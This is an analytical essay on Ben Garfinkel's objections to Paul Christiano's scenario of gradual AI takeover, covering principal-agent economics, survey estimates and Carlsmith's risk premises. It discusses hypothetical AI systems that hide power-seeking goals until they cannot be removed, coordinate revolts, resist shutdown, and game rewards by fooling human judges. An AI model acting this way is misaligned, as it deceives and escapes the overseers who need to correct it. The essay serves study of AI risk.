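# Ben Garfinkel's reservations about Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like"

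## Christiano's scenario and Garfinkel's reasons for giving it limited weight

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how artificial intelligence could end human control of the future without any one system suddenly seizing power. Christiano, an American AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found arguments of this kind plausible but not developed enough to justify redirecting large sums of money and many careers. He gave his reasons in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long interview published on 9 July 2020 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. By May 2023, when he appeared on Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, he was acting director of the Centre for the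 Governance of AI, a research organisation.

### The classic arguments and Christiano's alternative

Both men were responding to an older case for worry, which Garfinkel calls the classic arguments. Nick Bostrom made it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky in earlier essays. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) summarised the usual story for a conference audience. A single AI system makes a massive jump in ability and soon outclasses every other system and every human. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended and cannot stop. In the standard example, a factory owner tells the system to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

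Two general claims support the story. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and power, because these help achieve most goals.

Christiano thinks failure will probably not look like this, and he offers *What failure looks like* as a more realistic picture. He assumes continuous progress, in which abilities grow step by step across many widely used systems. He also assumes that developers fail at intent alignment, that is, at building AI that tries to do what its users or developers want. Replying to a comment, he explained that he chose an undramatic setting because he wanted readers to separate objections to there being any risk at all from objections to aggravating factors such as war or very fast progress.

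In the first half of the essay, which describes the proxy-gaming scenario, Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly but badly for other goals, and that machine learning will widen this gap. Institutions therefore pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. A police force, for example, aims to reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security. Using powerful AI, it eventually meets both targets by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. People fix the proxies for a while, but the fixes become too complex for human reasoning, so people delegate that work to AI systems that also have measurable targets. Later writers call a similar loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

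In the second half of Christiano's scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. He uses "influence" to mean control over resources and armed force as well as the power to persuade. Training tries out a vast number of candidate policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends would also score well, because performing well is how a system gains influence. Such systems would be useful for as long as that served their ends. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them would stop cooperating at once, and people could no longer remove them. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders find that their automated forces do not respond to an order.

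### What Garfinkel said

Garfinkel's best-developed objections are to the classic arguments, and they mostly don't apply to Christiano's essay. In the 2018 talk, he doubted that a single system would make a massive jump. He also pointed out that the paperclip story has the order of events backwards. Its designers build a mind and then give it a goal, whereas machine-learning developers first set up feedback and the system grows more able under it. He doubted, too, that human preferences are uniquely hard for a machine to learn, since developers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either. Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on a jump or on systems misunderstanding people. His systems come out of ordinary training, and the influence-seekers in the second half of his essay may understand human wishes perfectly well.

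Garfinkel had a different complaint about the newer arguments. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he said that the more rigorous arguments had not convinced him, and that the ones he found more sympathetic rested on "a couple of blog posts". He named Christiano's essay once, as an example, and did not go through its premises or try to refute it. Robin Hanson, an economist, did attack a premise, that smarter agents are harder to keep in check. The timing also matters a little, because Garfinkel recorded the interview most of a year before it came out, when the essay was only some months old and people had had little time to build on it.

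Garfinkel explained his attitude with a comparison to mathematics. A mathematician who finds gaps in a proof knows that the argument fails as written, but may still see the intuition behind it and suspect that someone could repair it by dropping or replacing an assumption or by filling the gaps. It is then reasonable to keep taking the theorem seriously, though not to treat it as proved. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, but the theorem turned out to be true. Mathematicians learn which of their hunches to trust, however, because proofs eventually succeed or fail. Garfinkel had noted in 2018 that people trying to influence the distant future get almost no feedback of that kind.

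Garfinkel also compared the newer arguments about AI with the case for climate change. Someone who doubts climate change can read a large literature on the mechanism, the measurements and the likely damage, and can see which criticisms the case has survived. Nobody could do that for the AI arguments in 2020.

Garfinkel also distrusts arguments built on vague concepts, and he gave "optimization power", "general intelligence" and "goals" as examples. That July, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that talk of goals is a useful but loose way to summarise behaviour, and that he saw no principled answer to the question of what his cat's utility function is. He did not make this criticism of Christiano, but it would apply more to the influence-seeking half of the scenario than to the proxy-gaming half, which uses everyday things such as reported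 crime and company profits. The influence-seeking half depends on "patterns" that seek influence, a category in which Christiano includes organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as well as AI systems. A critic could fairly ask what would count as finding such a pattern inside a trained model.

Garfinkel's career advice in the interview reflected these reservations. He thought that a machine-learning researcher who wants to improve the long-run future may well choose to work on alignment, but that nobody should pressure people drawn to another cause to drop it for AI. This fits with what he wrote in the question session, where he said most established safety researchers had already moved on from the classic arguments, while people outside that core still relied on them when deciding what to do with their lives.

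### His numbers, and why he still called the work a priority

In the same session, Garfinkel put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next century at 0.1 to 1 per cent. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. By then he had cut his estimate of the danger from safety failures roughly tenfold. He thought the new figure was low for his field but not uniquely so. A commenter who kept a database of published estimates had seen only one lower.

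Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Garfinkel's, because it counts partial losses and has no hundred-year limit, while Garfinkel's covers catastrophes from AI of every sort. If one ignores these differences and treats a catastrophe as the loss of nearly everything, Christiano's estimate is between ten and two hundred times Garfinkel's.

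Yet Garfinkel opened the session by calling AI safety and AI governance "high-priority research areas", and he described his own estimate as more than enough to justify a lot of work and concern. In a world of nearly eight billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of almost eight million lives, not counting future generations. In 2018 he had estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on the technical or governance side with very long-term effects in mind, so one more could plausibly do a lot of good. His doubts were about whether a whole movement should shift much of its money and talent to the field, a decision that depends far more on how strong the arguments are.

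Readers have sometimes mistaken Garfinkel's objections to particular arguments for existential risk from AI for a rejection of the risk itself. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) includes both the interview and the 2018 talk. Including them overstates his position, since he still shared much of the concern.

He also thought the old and new arguments shared an "intuitive core", as he put it in the session. The core is that AI systems more powerful than people, with goals that diverge from people's, would be bad because nobody could stop them, and that subtle but very important divergences might be hard to rule out. It doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. He was unsure whether anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument that works, and he expected to still feel drawn to it even if the newer versions also had major problems.

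### Whether a thin argument deserves little weight

Garfinkel's best support for giving little weight to an argument that has been little worked out is that many people accepted the classic arguments for years before they took the gaps seriously. On one of his slides, he drew the lesson that "we should also worry about our ability to assess new arguments". In 2018 he had warned of what he called justification drift. If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest keep changing, its members may be reasoning towards a conclusion they already like. A move from Bostrom's story to Christiano's could look like an example of this.

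In the July session, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected that people there had noticed many of the problems and written about them. Garfinkel agreed, and added that Hanson and Katja Grace had published good critiques more than a decade earlier. I think this makes Garfinkel's worry more serious, if anything, because the criticisms were available and most people did not act on them.

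Another commenter offered a more innocent explanation of the apparent drift, suggesting that Christiano may have been publishing concerns he had held all along. Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in his essay were new.

A more basic reply is that a short argument can be sound. The number of pages written about a danger has no bearing on whether the danger is real. What thin support should lower is one's confidence in the reasoning, and that is only one term in the sum:

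P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(catastrophe if unsound)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives Christiano's reasoning a 10 per cent chance of being right, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if it is. These figures are neither Christiano's nor Garfinkel's. Together they imply at least a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the top of Garfinkel's range. To get down to 0.1 per cent, a person needs some positive reason to think catastrophe unlikely.

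Garfinkel expected gradual progress to bring early warnings. He also wrote, about man-made risks in general, that killing virtually everyone seems really hard and that civilisations have recovered from major collapses. These last two points are reasons to doubt extinction and permanent collapse, but they apply much less to the proxy-gaming scenario, in which nobody has to die and the economy grows for a while as people lose their say over its direction.

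*What failure looks like* leaves open the quantities a funder would want. The essay describes what would happen if intent alignment failed, but does not estimate how likely that failure is. Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, though he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. So Garfinkel's description of the state of the argument was fair, and Christiano would probably not have disputed it.

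Another reply to this complaint is that a neglected risk may deserve money precisely because nobody has examined it. Paying a few researchers for a year or two costs little compared with a mistake in either direction. Garfinkel accepted this, and had said in 2018 that thinking through the case for prioritising AI could be especially valuable because the results might shape spending for years. However, this is a much stronger reason to pay people to test the argument than to steer hundreds of careers on the assumption that it will hold up.

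One participant in the July session doubted that even the testing would change much. He guessed that if everyone tripled the probability they gave to a sudden leap by one AI system, what they ought to do would change by at most about 10 per cent, after accounting for their own skills and for work that helps whether or not one happens. Garfinkel disagreed, and called the likelihood of a sudden leap one of the biggest factors in estimates of the risk.

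Sammy Martin, another participant, defended the older arguments as incomplete. He argued that the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the expectation of eventually fast progress are all correct and necessary, but that they predict catastrophe only when combined with further premises about how developers will actually build AI. He thought the newer arguments supply those premises. He compared the process to the early years of a scientific field, when a vague picture gradually fills in, and concluded that the older arguments' failures are a weaker reason for distrust than Garfinkel supposed. Garfinkel did not think the orthogonality or instrumental convergence thesis was false as usually stated, but he thought they were nowhere near sufficient to establish a high level of risk. He regarded whether growth will become much faster as an open question in economics.

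Martin's point weakens the charge of justification drift, because adding premises to an argument is different from abandoning it for another. It does less to support the conclusion. If the old theses were never enough, the conclusion depends on the new premises, which existed only in a few posts.

The AISafety.com Reading Group, an online discussion group, responded to Garfinkel's 158-minute interview with an 80-minute video, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on scrutinizing classic AI*. Its main charge is that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the published debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. The group's presenter also thought a spoken interview was badly suited to close criticism of texts because it lacks precise wording and references. Lempel answered by pointing to written versions of some of Garfinkel's arguments. If the main charge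 is right, the classic arguments failed less badly than Garfinkel thought, which weakens the lesson he drew from their track record but does not make Christiano's essay any better worked out.

### What researchers in the field believed

A month after the interview came out, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 answered. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then divided the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all. The five were Bostrom's single hostile superintelligence, one from each half of Christiano's essay, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI.

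The median probability for each of the five scenarios fell between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed sharply despite the similar medians. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10 per cent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Few felt sure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Sixty-nine per cent said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field.

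Much like Garfinkel, Clarke and colleagues concluded that the less-studied scenarios needed much more analysis. Garfinkel gives thinly supported scenarios less weight, but their respondents rated each half of Christiano's essay about as likely as the superintelligence story, which had received far more scrutiny. The respondents may not have thought thin support was a reason to discount a scenario, or scrutiny may have weakened the superintelligence story enough to offset its initial advantage, and the survey results cannot show which explanation is right.

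The survey has other considerable limits. Its answers are conditional on a catastrophe, so they do not show how likely respondents thought one was. The scenarios overlapped, and at least one respondent was unsure whether to count disasters that better AI would have prevented. The respondents had also already chosen to work on the problem, as Scott Alexander stressed in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. He reported that their median estimate of an AI catastrophe was about 10 per cent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Multiplying that median by the conditional ones gives roughly 1 per cent for each half of Christiano's essay. Medians do not strictly combine this way, but the result suggests that a typical respondent considered each half alone about as likely as Garfinkel, at the top of his range, considered all kinds of AI catastrophe combined.

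## Whether smarter AI agents make delegation worse

Garfinkel singled out one dispute about Christiano's essay as unfinished. The dispute is over whether people lose more when they delegate to smarter agents. It began with Robin Hanson's blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), which argues that Christiano's fears do not fit what economists know about delegation.

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who may not act in the principal's interest. A shop owner, for example, cannot watch everything the manager does. An agency rent is what the manager gains, beyond the pay needed to hire him, because the owner and rival managers cannot see everything he knows and does. The owner can also lose without the manager gaining, which Hanson calls agency failure. For example, a cautious manager might turn down a good deal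 to avoid blame.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson read Christiano as predicting that rents and failures will grow with AI's abilities until people are catastrophically worse off than before. He thought it more natural to expect losses to grow in proportion to economic activity. Suppose an economy yields 100 and principals lose 10 of that through their agents. If AI raises the yield to 1,000 and the losses to 100, the principals keep 900 instead of 90. They would be worse off than before only if losses exceeded 910, or 91 per cent of output.

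Hanson lists many conditions that economists have found make delegation harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but not greater intelligence. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson describes as infinitely smart, and the rents in their models still tend to be modest. If intelligence alone made agents ruinous, one would expect to see it in these models.

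Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable adviser, or when the whole pool of advisers improves, and Hanson suspected that the child does better. He allowed that AI might be an exception, but he put the burden of argument on those who think so, because Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers under "principal-agent". He added that even if the problem were unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve it long before anyone knows the details.

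### Christiano's reply

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implies extremely high rents. He said it doesn't. Ordinary rents make AI systems richer as a group, so people, who used to be the only powerful group, acquire a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thought people would probably be wealthier with AI than without it, but would still lose something because they also care about "our fraction of influence over the future", which would shrink.

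On this account, the damage comes after the transaction that economists study. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an employee who buys a gun with the money she earned and later shoots her employer. The shooting is very bad for the employer, but it isn't an agency rent. A theory of how much agents can extract doesn't cover what they later do with their gains, including whether influence-seeking systems would start a conflict.

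Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while", suggesting they later get poorer. Garfinkel seems to have read the essay the same way. Carlier and Davidson credit him with objecting to the proxy-gaming half on the grounds that societies have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, and things have kept getting better. That is decent evidence against a prediction that people become poorer, but it has much less bearing on whether they lose influence, because people ran the institutions that pursued those proxies.

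Christiano had given Hanson a similar answer in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded that September, Hanson said the answer had left him "baffled" because he had thought the agency problem was the whole point of the essay. Without that problem, he saw only a worry about redistribution of wealth. Any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he saw no clear reason why AI would do so more, or more suddenly, than other changes, or why anyone should start work on it early.

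Hanson's post mentioned a well-known concern that useful AI systems might earn and save until they controlled most capital, but he treated it as different from Christiano's. After the clarification, the two concerns are similar, and differ mainly in that Christiano's systems grow rich from rents rather than from the ordinary pay Hanson described.

### How ordinary rents could add up

A simple calculation shows how people could grow much richer and still end up owning less than half of everything. The numbers are an illustration and come from neither man. Suppose that people own everything at the start and that total wealth doubles each period. AI systems keep 10 per cent of the gains on human-owned wealth and reinvest all they have. People who begin with 100 gain 100 and give up 10 of it, so they end the first period with 190 out of 200. Human wealth grows by a factor of 1.9 each period while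 total wealth grows by a factor of 2. After n periods:

human share = (1.9 / 2)^n = 0.95^n

The share is 51.3 per cent after 13 periods and 48.8 per cent after 14. By then human wealth has grown about 7,990-fold, and AI systems have never taken more than a tenth of what people's own wealth earned.

The result depends on AI systems being able to own wealth or something like it. Hanson pointed out that slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence, and that the owners of AI could take most of what it generates. In that case, the same arithmetic would show wealth moving from some people to others. Carlier and Davidson suggest that rents might take the form of computing power that a system uses for its own purposes, but note that a system that people switch off after each run would have trouble carrying anything over to the next.

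The calculation also assumes that AI systems save everything. If they spent their rents as they received them, they would never build up a share. The result depends just as much on competition. If competition cut the rent from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, people would keep their majority until period 139. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition between them, but complex tasks and difficult monitoring would raise rents.

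Wei Dai doubted that imperfect monitoring creates rents at all. An early version of Carlier and Davidson's post said economists had confirmed that agents get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. In the comments, Dai pointed to a model with both conditions in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets no rent. He suspected that the rents come from a lack of competition instead. Carlier and Davidson agreed they had overstated the point and changed "will" to "could".

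Private information does matter. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that if both sides know the same things, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even an agent with different goals serve her. AI systems have plenty of private information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists text only the agent has read, internal workings nobody can easily interpret, and reasoning the agent may not reveal.

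In the usual models, however, hidden effort produces a rent only if the principal cannot fine the agent or charge it for the job, a condition economists call limited liability. Suppose hard work costs an agent 10 and raises the chance of success from one third to two thirds, and the principal sees only whether the task succeeds. The bonus for success must be at least 30 for the extra third of a chance to cover the effort. With a bonus of 30, the agent expects to receive 20 for work that costs it 10, which leaves it a rent of 10. If the principal could charge 10 in advance, the rent would vanish. Dai was therefore right that imperfect monitoring is not enough by itself. An AI system without assets could not pay such a fee and so would keep its rent, but it is unclear whether effort costs an AI system anything.

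### What the economic models leave out

The perfectly rational agents in Hanson's argument usually work for perfectly rational principals, whereas Christiano's readers worry about agents that outthink the people they work for. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted contract theorists, but found only two papers with a principal less rational than the agent. Takuro Yamashita, a microeconomist, told them that economists could build such models but mostly hadn't, because they didn't need them for the questions they were studying. One reader of the post noted that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, a real weakness when so much depends on how few papers they found.

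A less capable principal may also not know what the agent is able to do. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist, imagined a principal who rewards cuts in carbon dioxide without thinking of a chemical reaction that would achieve them but indirectly kill everyone. She could end up paying the agent to set off that reaction. Garrett thought economists had given such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. Hanson answered in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He argued that economists would have plenty of reason to add this feature to their models if leaving it out missed a large part of real agency problems, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even when their conclusions are obvious.

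Carlier and Davidson also found that results in this field are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Hanson replied that thousands of critics have said the same about economic theory, and that one could say it about theory in any field. He also complained that they had overstated his claim, because he had only said who bore the burden of argument and had never called the research strong evidence against high rents. His correction is fair, and anyone who predicts enormous rents should still explain why, but Christiano was no longer predicting them once he had clarified his position.

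Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought this assumption was decisive, and answered Hanson's example with real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. A commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen only cases that ended badly. Advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers, so the useful comparison is whether child rulers are overthrown more often, and Armstrong gave no figures for that. His examples do show how badly delegation can end when no institution is strong enough to punish the agent.

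Carlier and Davidson, crediting Garfinkel with the point, replied that people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. Another commenter doubted this. People might keep using the systems because the benefits outweighed the losses, or because the systems behaved well until it was too late. In the proxy-gaming scenario, most people might be content and growing richer. The calculation above supports this objection, since someone who keeps 90 per cent of a large gain has little reason to give that up to avoid losing the other 10.

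### Research on AI agents since 2025

In 2020 Carlier and Davidson knew of no work on rents extracted by AI agents. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) later studied agents that may know more than their principals but want different things. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, they proved that, under their assumptions, a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if she would come to share the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and values. For a limited class of decisions, a misaligned agent can still be worth using when its better knowledge or wider range of options outweighs the difference in values.

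Hanson's young ruler choosing a treasurer is an example of the limited case, while a society that hands over most of its decisions is much closer to the demanding case. A wider range of options can also be a reason not to delegate, because a capable system may be able to do things that people can't, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may encounter situations that people never would.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) treats the company that supplies an AI model as the agent, since it can secretly run a cheaper model than the customer wants. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but checking it costs the customer another 1. Paying and checking use up the entire value, so the customer gains nothing. He is still no worse off than without the deal, because in the paper's contract model he can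 always decline to pay for good work. This option helps explain why such contract models do not produce catastrophes, but a society that depended on AI might no longer have it.

Researchers disagree about how well the usual remedies work on AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), incentive pay "has no purchase" on them. By contrast, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) sees no need for a separate theory of artificial agents, and stresses that principals can control an AI agent's access to tools, computing resources and deployment. As long as they keep that control, principals may be able to hold rents down without paying for good behaviour.

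Bargaining experiments give a rough idea of whether AI systems could extract much. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), consumers and sellers negotiated through AI agents, and users with weaker agents lost money to those with stronger ones. Because the losses fell on the other party to the deal rather than the stronger agent's own user, this is a reason to hire the smarter agent, much as Hanson would expect. It also puts pressure on everyone else to delegate to agents at least as capable.

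Other tests found less skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably get better deals from knowing it. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 AI negotiators tested captured less of the available gain when the other side gave informative cues. An agent that cannot profit from what it knows will not collect much rent. Both tests date from May 2026, though, and stronger models have appeared since. The agents were also bargaining on behalf of a principal, so the results are evidence about their skill but not about whether they would keep the proceeds. The 10 per cent in the calculation above is still a guess.

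### What Garfinkel accepted

In the July 2020 question session, a participant asked whether Hanson's critique still deserved more attention. Garfinkel replied that there was more thinking to do, but that he was "pretty persuaded" by Carlier and Davidson. They had concluded that existing research on delegation provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario, although new models might help to estimate the rents. By accepting this, Garfinkel gave up one possible reason to doubt the scenario, that a mature branch of economics already contradicts it, but he didn't gain a reason to believe it. Nobody had estimated the rents or shown that AI systems would keep them, and he had called for fuller arguments because of gaps like these.

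Hanson's objection about timing also holds. In the calculation, people still own about 70 per cent of everything after seven periods, so they have time to respond if they can see what is happening and the AI systems do not resist.

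## Whether influence-seeking systems would be noticed in time

Time to respond helps only if people can tell that something is wrong. In the influence-seeking scenario they may not be able to, because the dangerous systems behave well until nobody can remove them. Garfinkel expected people to notice because, if AI improves gradually, clumsy attempts at deception should appear well before any that could end human control. He expected developers to change course in response. Christiano accepts much of the prediction about early attempts at deception, but his scenario mainly challenges the prediction that developers would change course.

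### The steps of the scenario

Christiano starts from the way training selects policies, the rules that turn what a system observes into what it does. He expects that, if progress continues, some policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. In *What failure looks like*, he expects some of these policies to seek influence, because influence is useful for many different goals and the developers intended only one specific goal. He also sees some hope, because training changes policies gradually and a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This only partly reassured him, because if the system's grasp of the goal is still imperfect once it is that clever, a little more influence-seeking would raise its score, just as a better grasp would.

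Counting possible goals is a weak way to predict what training will produce. Garfinkel illustrated this to Lempel and colleagues with aeroplane windows. Nearly every combination of open and closed windows has at least one open, but it would be silly to predict that manufacturers will build aeroplanes with open windows. The prediction depends on whether the training process favours harmless systems. Jan Kulveit, commenting under Christiano's post, suggested that it might, because influence-seeking could take more computation than just doing the task, and developers could penalise the extra computation. Tobias Baumann pointed out that people and companies seek influence all the time, and that societies usually keep them in check to some degree. He thought AI could make this old problem better or worse. These are reasons to doubt that influence-seeking systems would be common.

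The influence-seekers then have to survive training. Erich Grunewald thought this step sounded circular, since training rewards good scores, not influence. Christiano answered with the example of a policy whose goal is to have paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that it must score well now to get paperclips later, so it does, and training keeps it.

John Maxwell raised the real case of an AI system that was trained on a boat-racing game with a badly chosen reward and collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. Maxwell argued that if doing what the developers really wanted is the best way to gain influence, the system should have finished the race to fool them into letting it keep playing. Christiano replied that he worried more about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection than about systems that seek influence as a means to a goal people gave them.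 A simpler explanation, which Maxwell considered and rejected, is that the system knew nothing about its supervisors and was too simple to do anything but misbehave openly.

Testing should catch some influence-seekers, but if developers give more control to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain control. Christiano thinks people need some advantage in understanding over influence-seekers to suppress them. When people can no longer outthink AI systems, they have to automate the checking too, using systems produced by the same kind of training. Garfinkel was more hopeful. He expected that in a gradual transition developers would have AI tools, unavailable in 2020, for examining other systems, though he called this one of his less robust points.

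In Christiano's scenario, companies, police forces and armies come to depend on AI, until people could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. He argues that influence-seeking systems would then care more about what they will control after a catastrophe than about staying on good terms with existing institutions. Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup simultaneously, but that this does not make simultaneous coups likely.

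Wei Dai answered that the systems might act anyway if they expected people to take their influence back later, or if a catastrophe would let them seize what people own. He also doubted that they would need much coordination. In China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders took power for themselves during the same breakdown. Ngo thought that coordinating against opposition would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He thought they would probably become that powerful if nobody solved alignment, but he was quite unsure.

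Another commenter, niplav, noticed that each system would have a reason to move before the others, and that early moves would make people more likely to respond. This supports Garfinkel's view, because a revolt that requires many systems to wait is harder to hide than one that requires only a single system to wait.

Ngo later reread the essay and complained that it was "all very vague". Christiano wrote that automated systems go off the rails, but not what they do, which shocks people could recover from, or whether the systems would need to control armies. Ngo lowered his credence in the scenario. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought Christiano's wording hid the fact that AI would end up controlling military force, and pointed to a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean social persuasion. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state.

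Christiano defends the vagueness of his account by saying that any precise story of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be the one that happens. That excuses vagueness about the catastrophe itself, but people also need to know what they would see beforehand. Christiano is more specific about this, and expects AI systems to fail badly from time to time. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to defend itself when people try to shut it down.

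### What Garfinkel expected people to see

Garfinkel stated his expectation about hidden goals in general and did not apply it to Christiano's essay. He was discussing mesa-optimisation, the idea that training can produce a system whose own goal differs from the one the developers were selecting for. Such a system has a reason to hide the difference, since people who knew of it would shut the system down or change it.

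His reply was that hiding is a skill, and that many systems would attempt it before any did it well. Children lie often even though they often get caught. His example from AI was a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding it. He also argued from numbers. Even if a lie succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a world with a great many AI systems will catch some of the liars. If the attempts are independent:

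P(at least one caught) = 1 − 0.9^n

This passes 90 per cent after 22 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. But they may not be, since a thousand copies of one model might all correctly judge that they can lie safely in the same situation.

The boat and the gripper are also weaker precedents than they look. The boat collected points without doing what its developers wanted. The gripper produced a false appearance that fooled human judges into rewarding it. Neither was pursuing lasting influence over people. Developers who saw many failures like these would learn that training often goes wrong and that human judges are easy to fool, but not how to recognise a system that behaves well in order to gain power later.

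In the July 2020 question session, Garfinkel said that people would build a murderous AI system by accident only if training methods that looked promising produced such systems and nobody noticed anything seriously wrong with the methods until it was too late. He doubted both conditions. He argued that someone who trained a cleaning robot only to minimise dust would see the mistake before the robot learned to operate door knobs, let alone take over the world. If progress were gradual, people would also have many training runs over several years in which to notice a fault and try remedies.

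All this depends on how fast change comes. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he put the chance of a very large jump in AI ability below 10 per cent. But he gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, even if the acceleration was smooth. In that case, warnings could still come in the right order but leave people little time to act on them.

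Christiano's main counter is that people may not get a warning shot, a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to recover from. He expects them to understand in general terms that AI systems can turn on them, but to struggle to say how large the risk is. Because reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive, they may wait for a clear warning shot. But if they are good at stopping small failures early, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Stopping a small failure can remove its cause, as Garfinkel hopes, or only the visible behaviour, leaving the better-hidden influence-seekers in place. The two outcomes would look much alike from outside, because the failures stop in both cases.

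### Carlsmith's report and Garfinkel's review

In 2020, Garfinkel said that even a 20-page blog post might be better than a 10-page one. The following year, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on the subject. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the argument into six premises about AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what having power over people would let them do. Like Christiano's, Carlsmith's argument does not require a single system to take over the world.

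Garfinkel gives a probability for every premise in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, so readers can see where he and Carlsmith disagree.

| Premise, by 2070, given those above it | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 30% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% |
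| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.4% |

Garfinkel's total is within his broader 2020 range of 0.1 to 1 per cent. The two men's totals differ by a factor of nearly 13, and the first and third premises account for a factor of almost six. Garfinkel's doubt that such systems would arrive by 2070 is unrelated to whether they would be safe. If they were certain to arrive, his other figures would give a total of 1.35 per cent.

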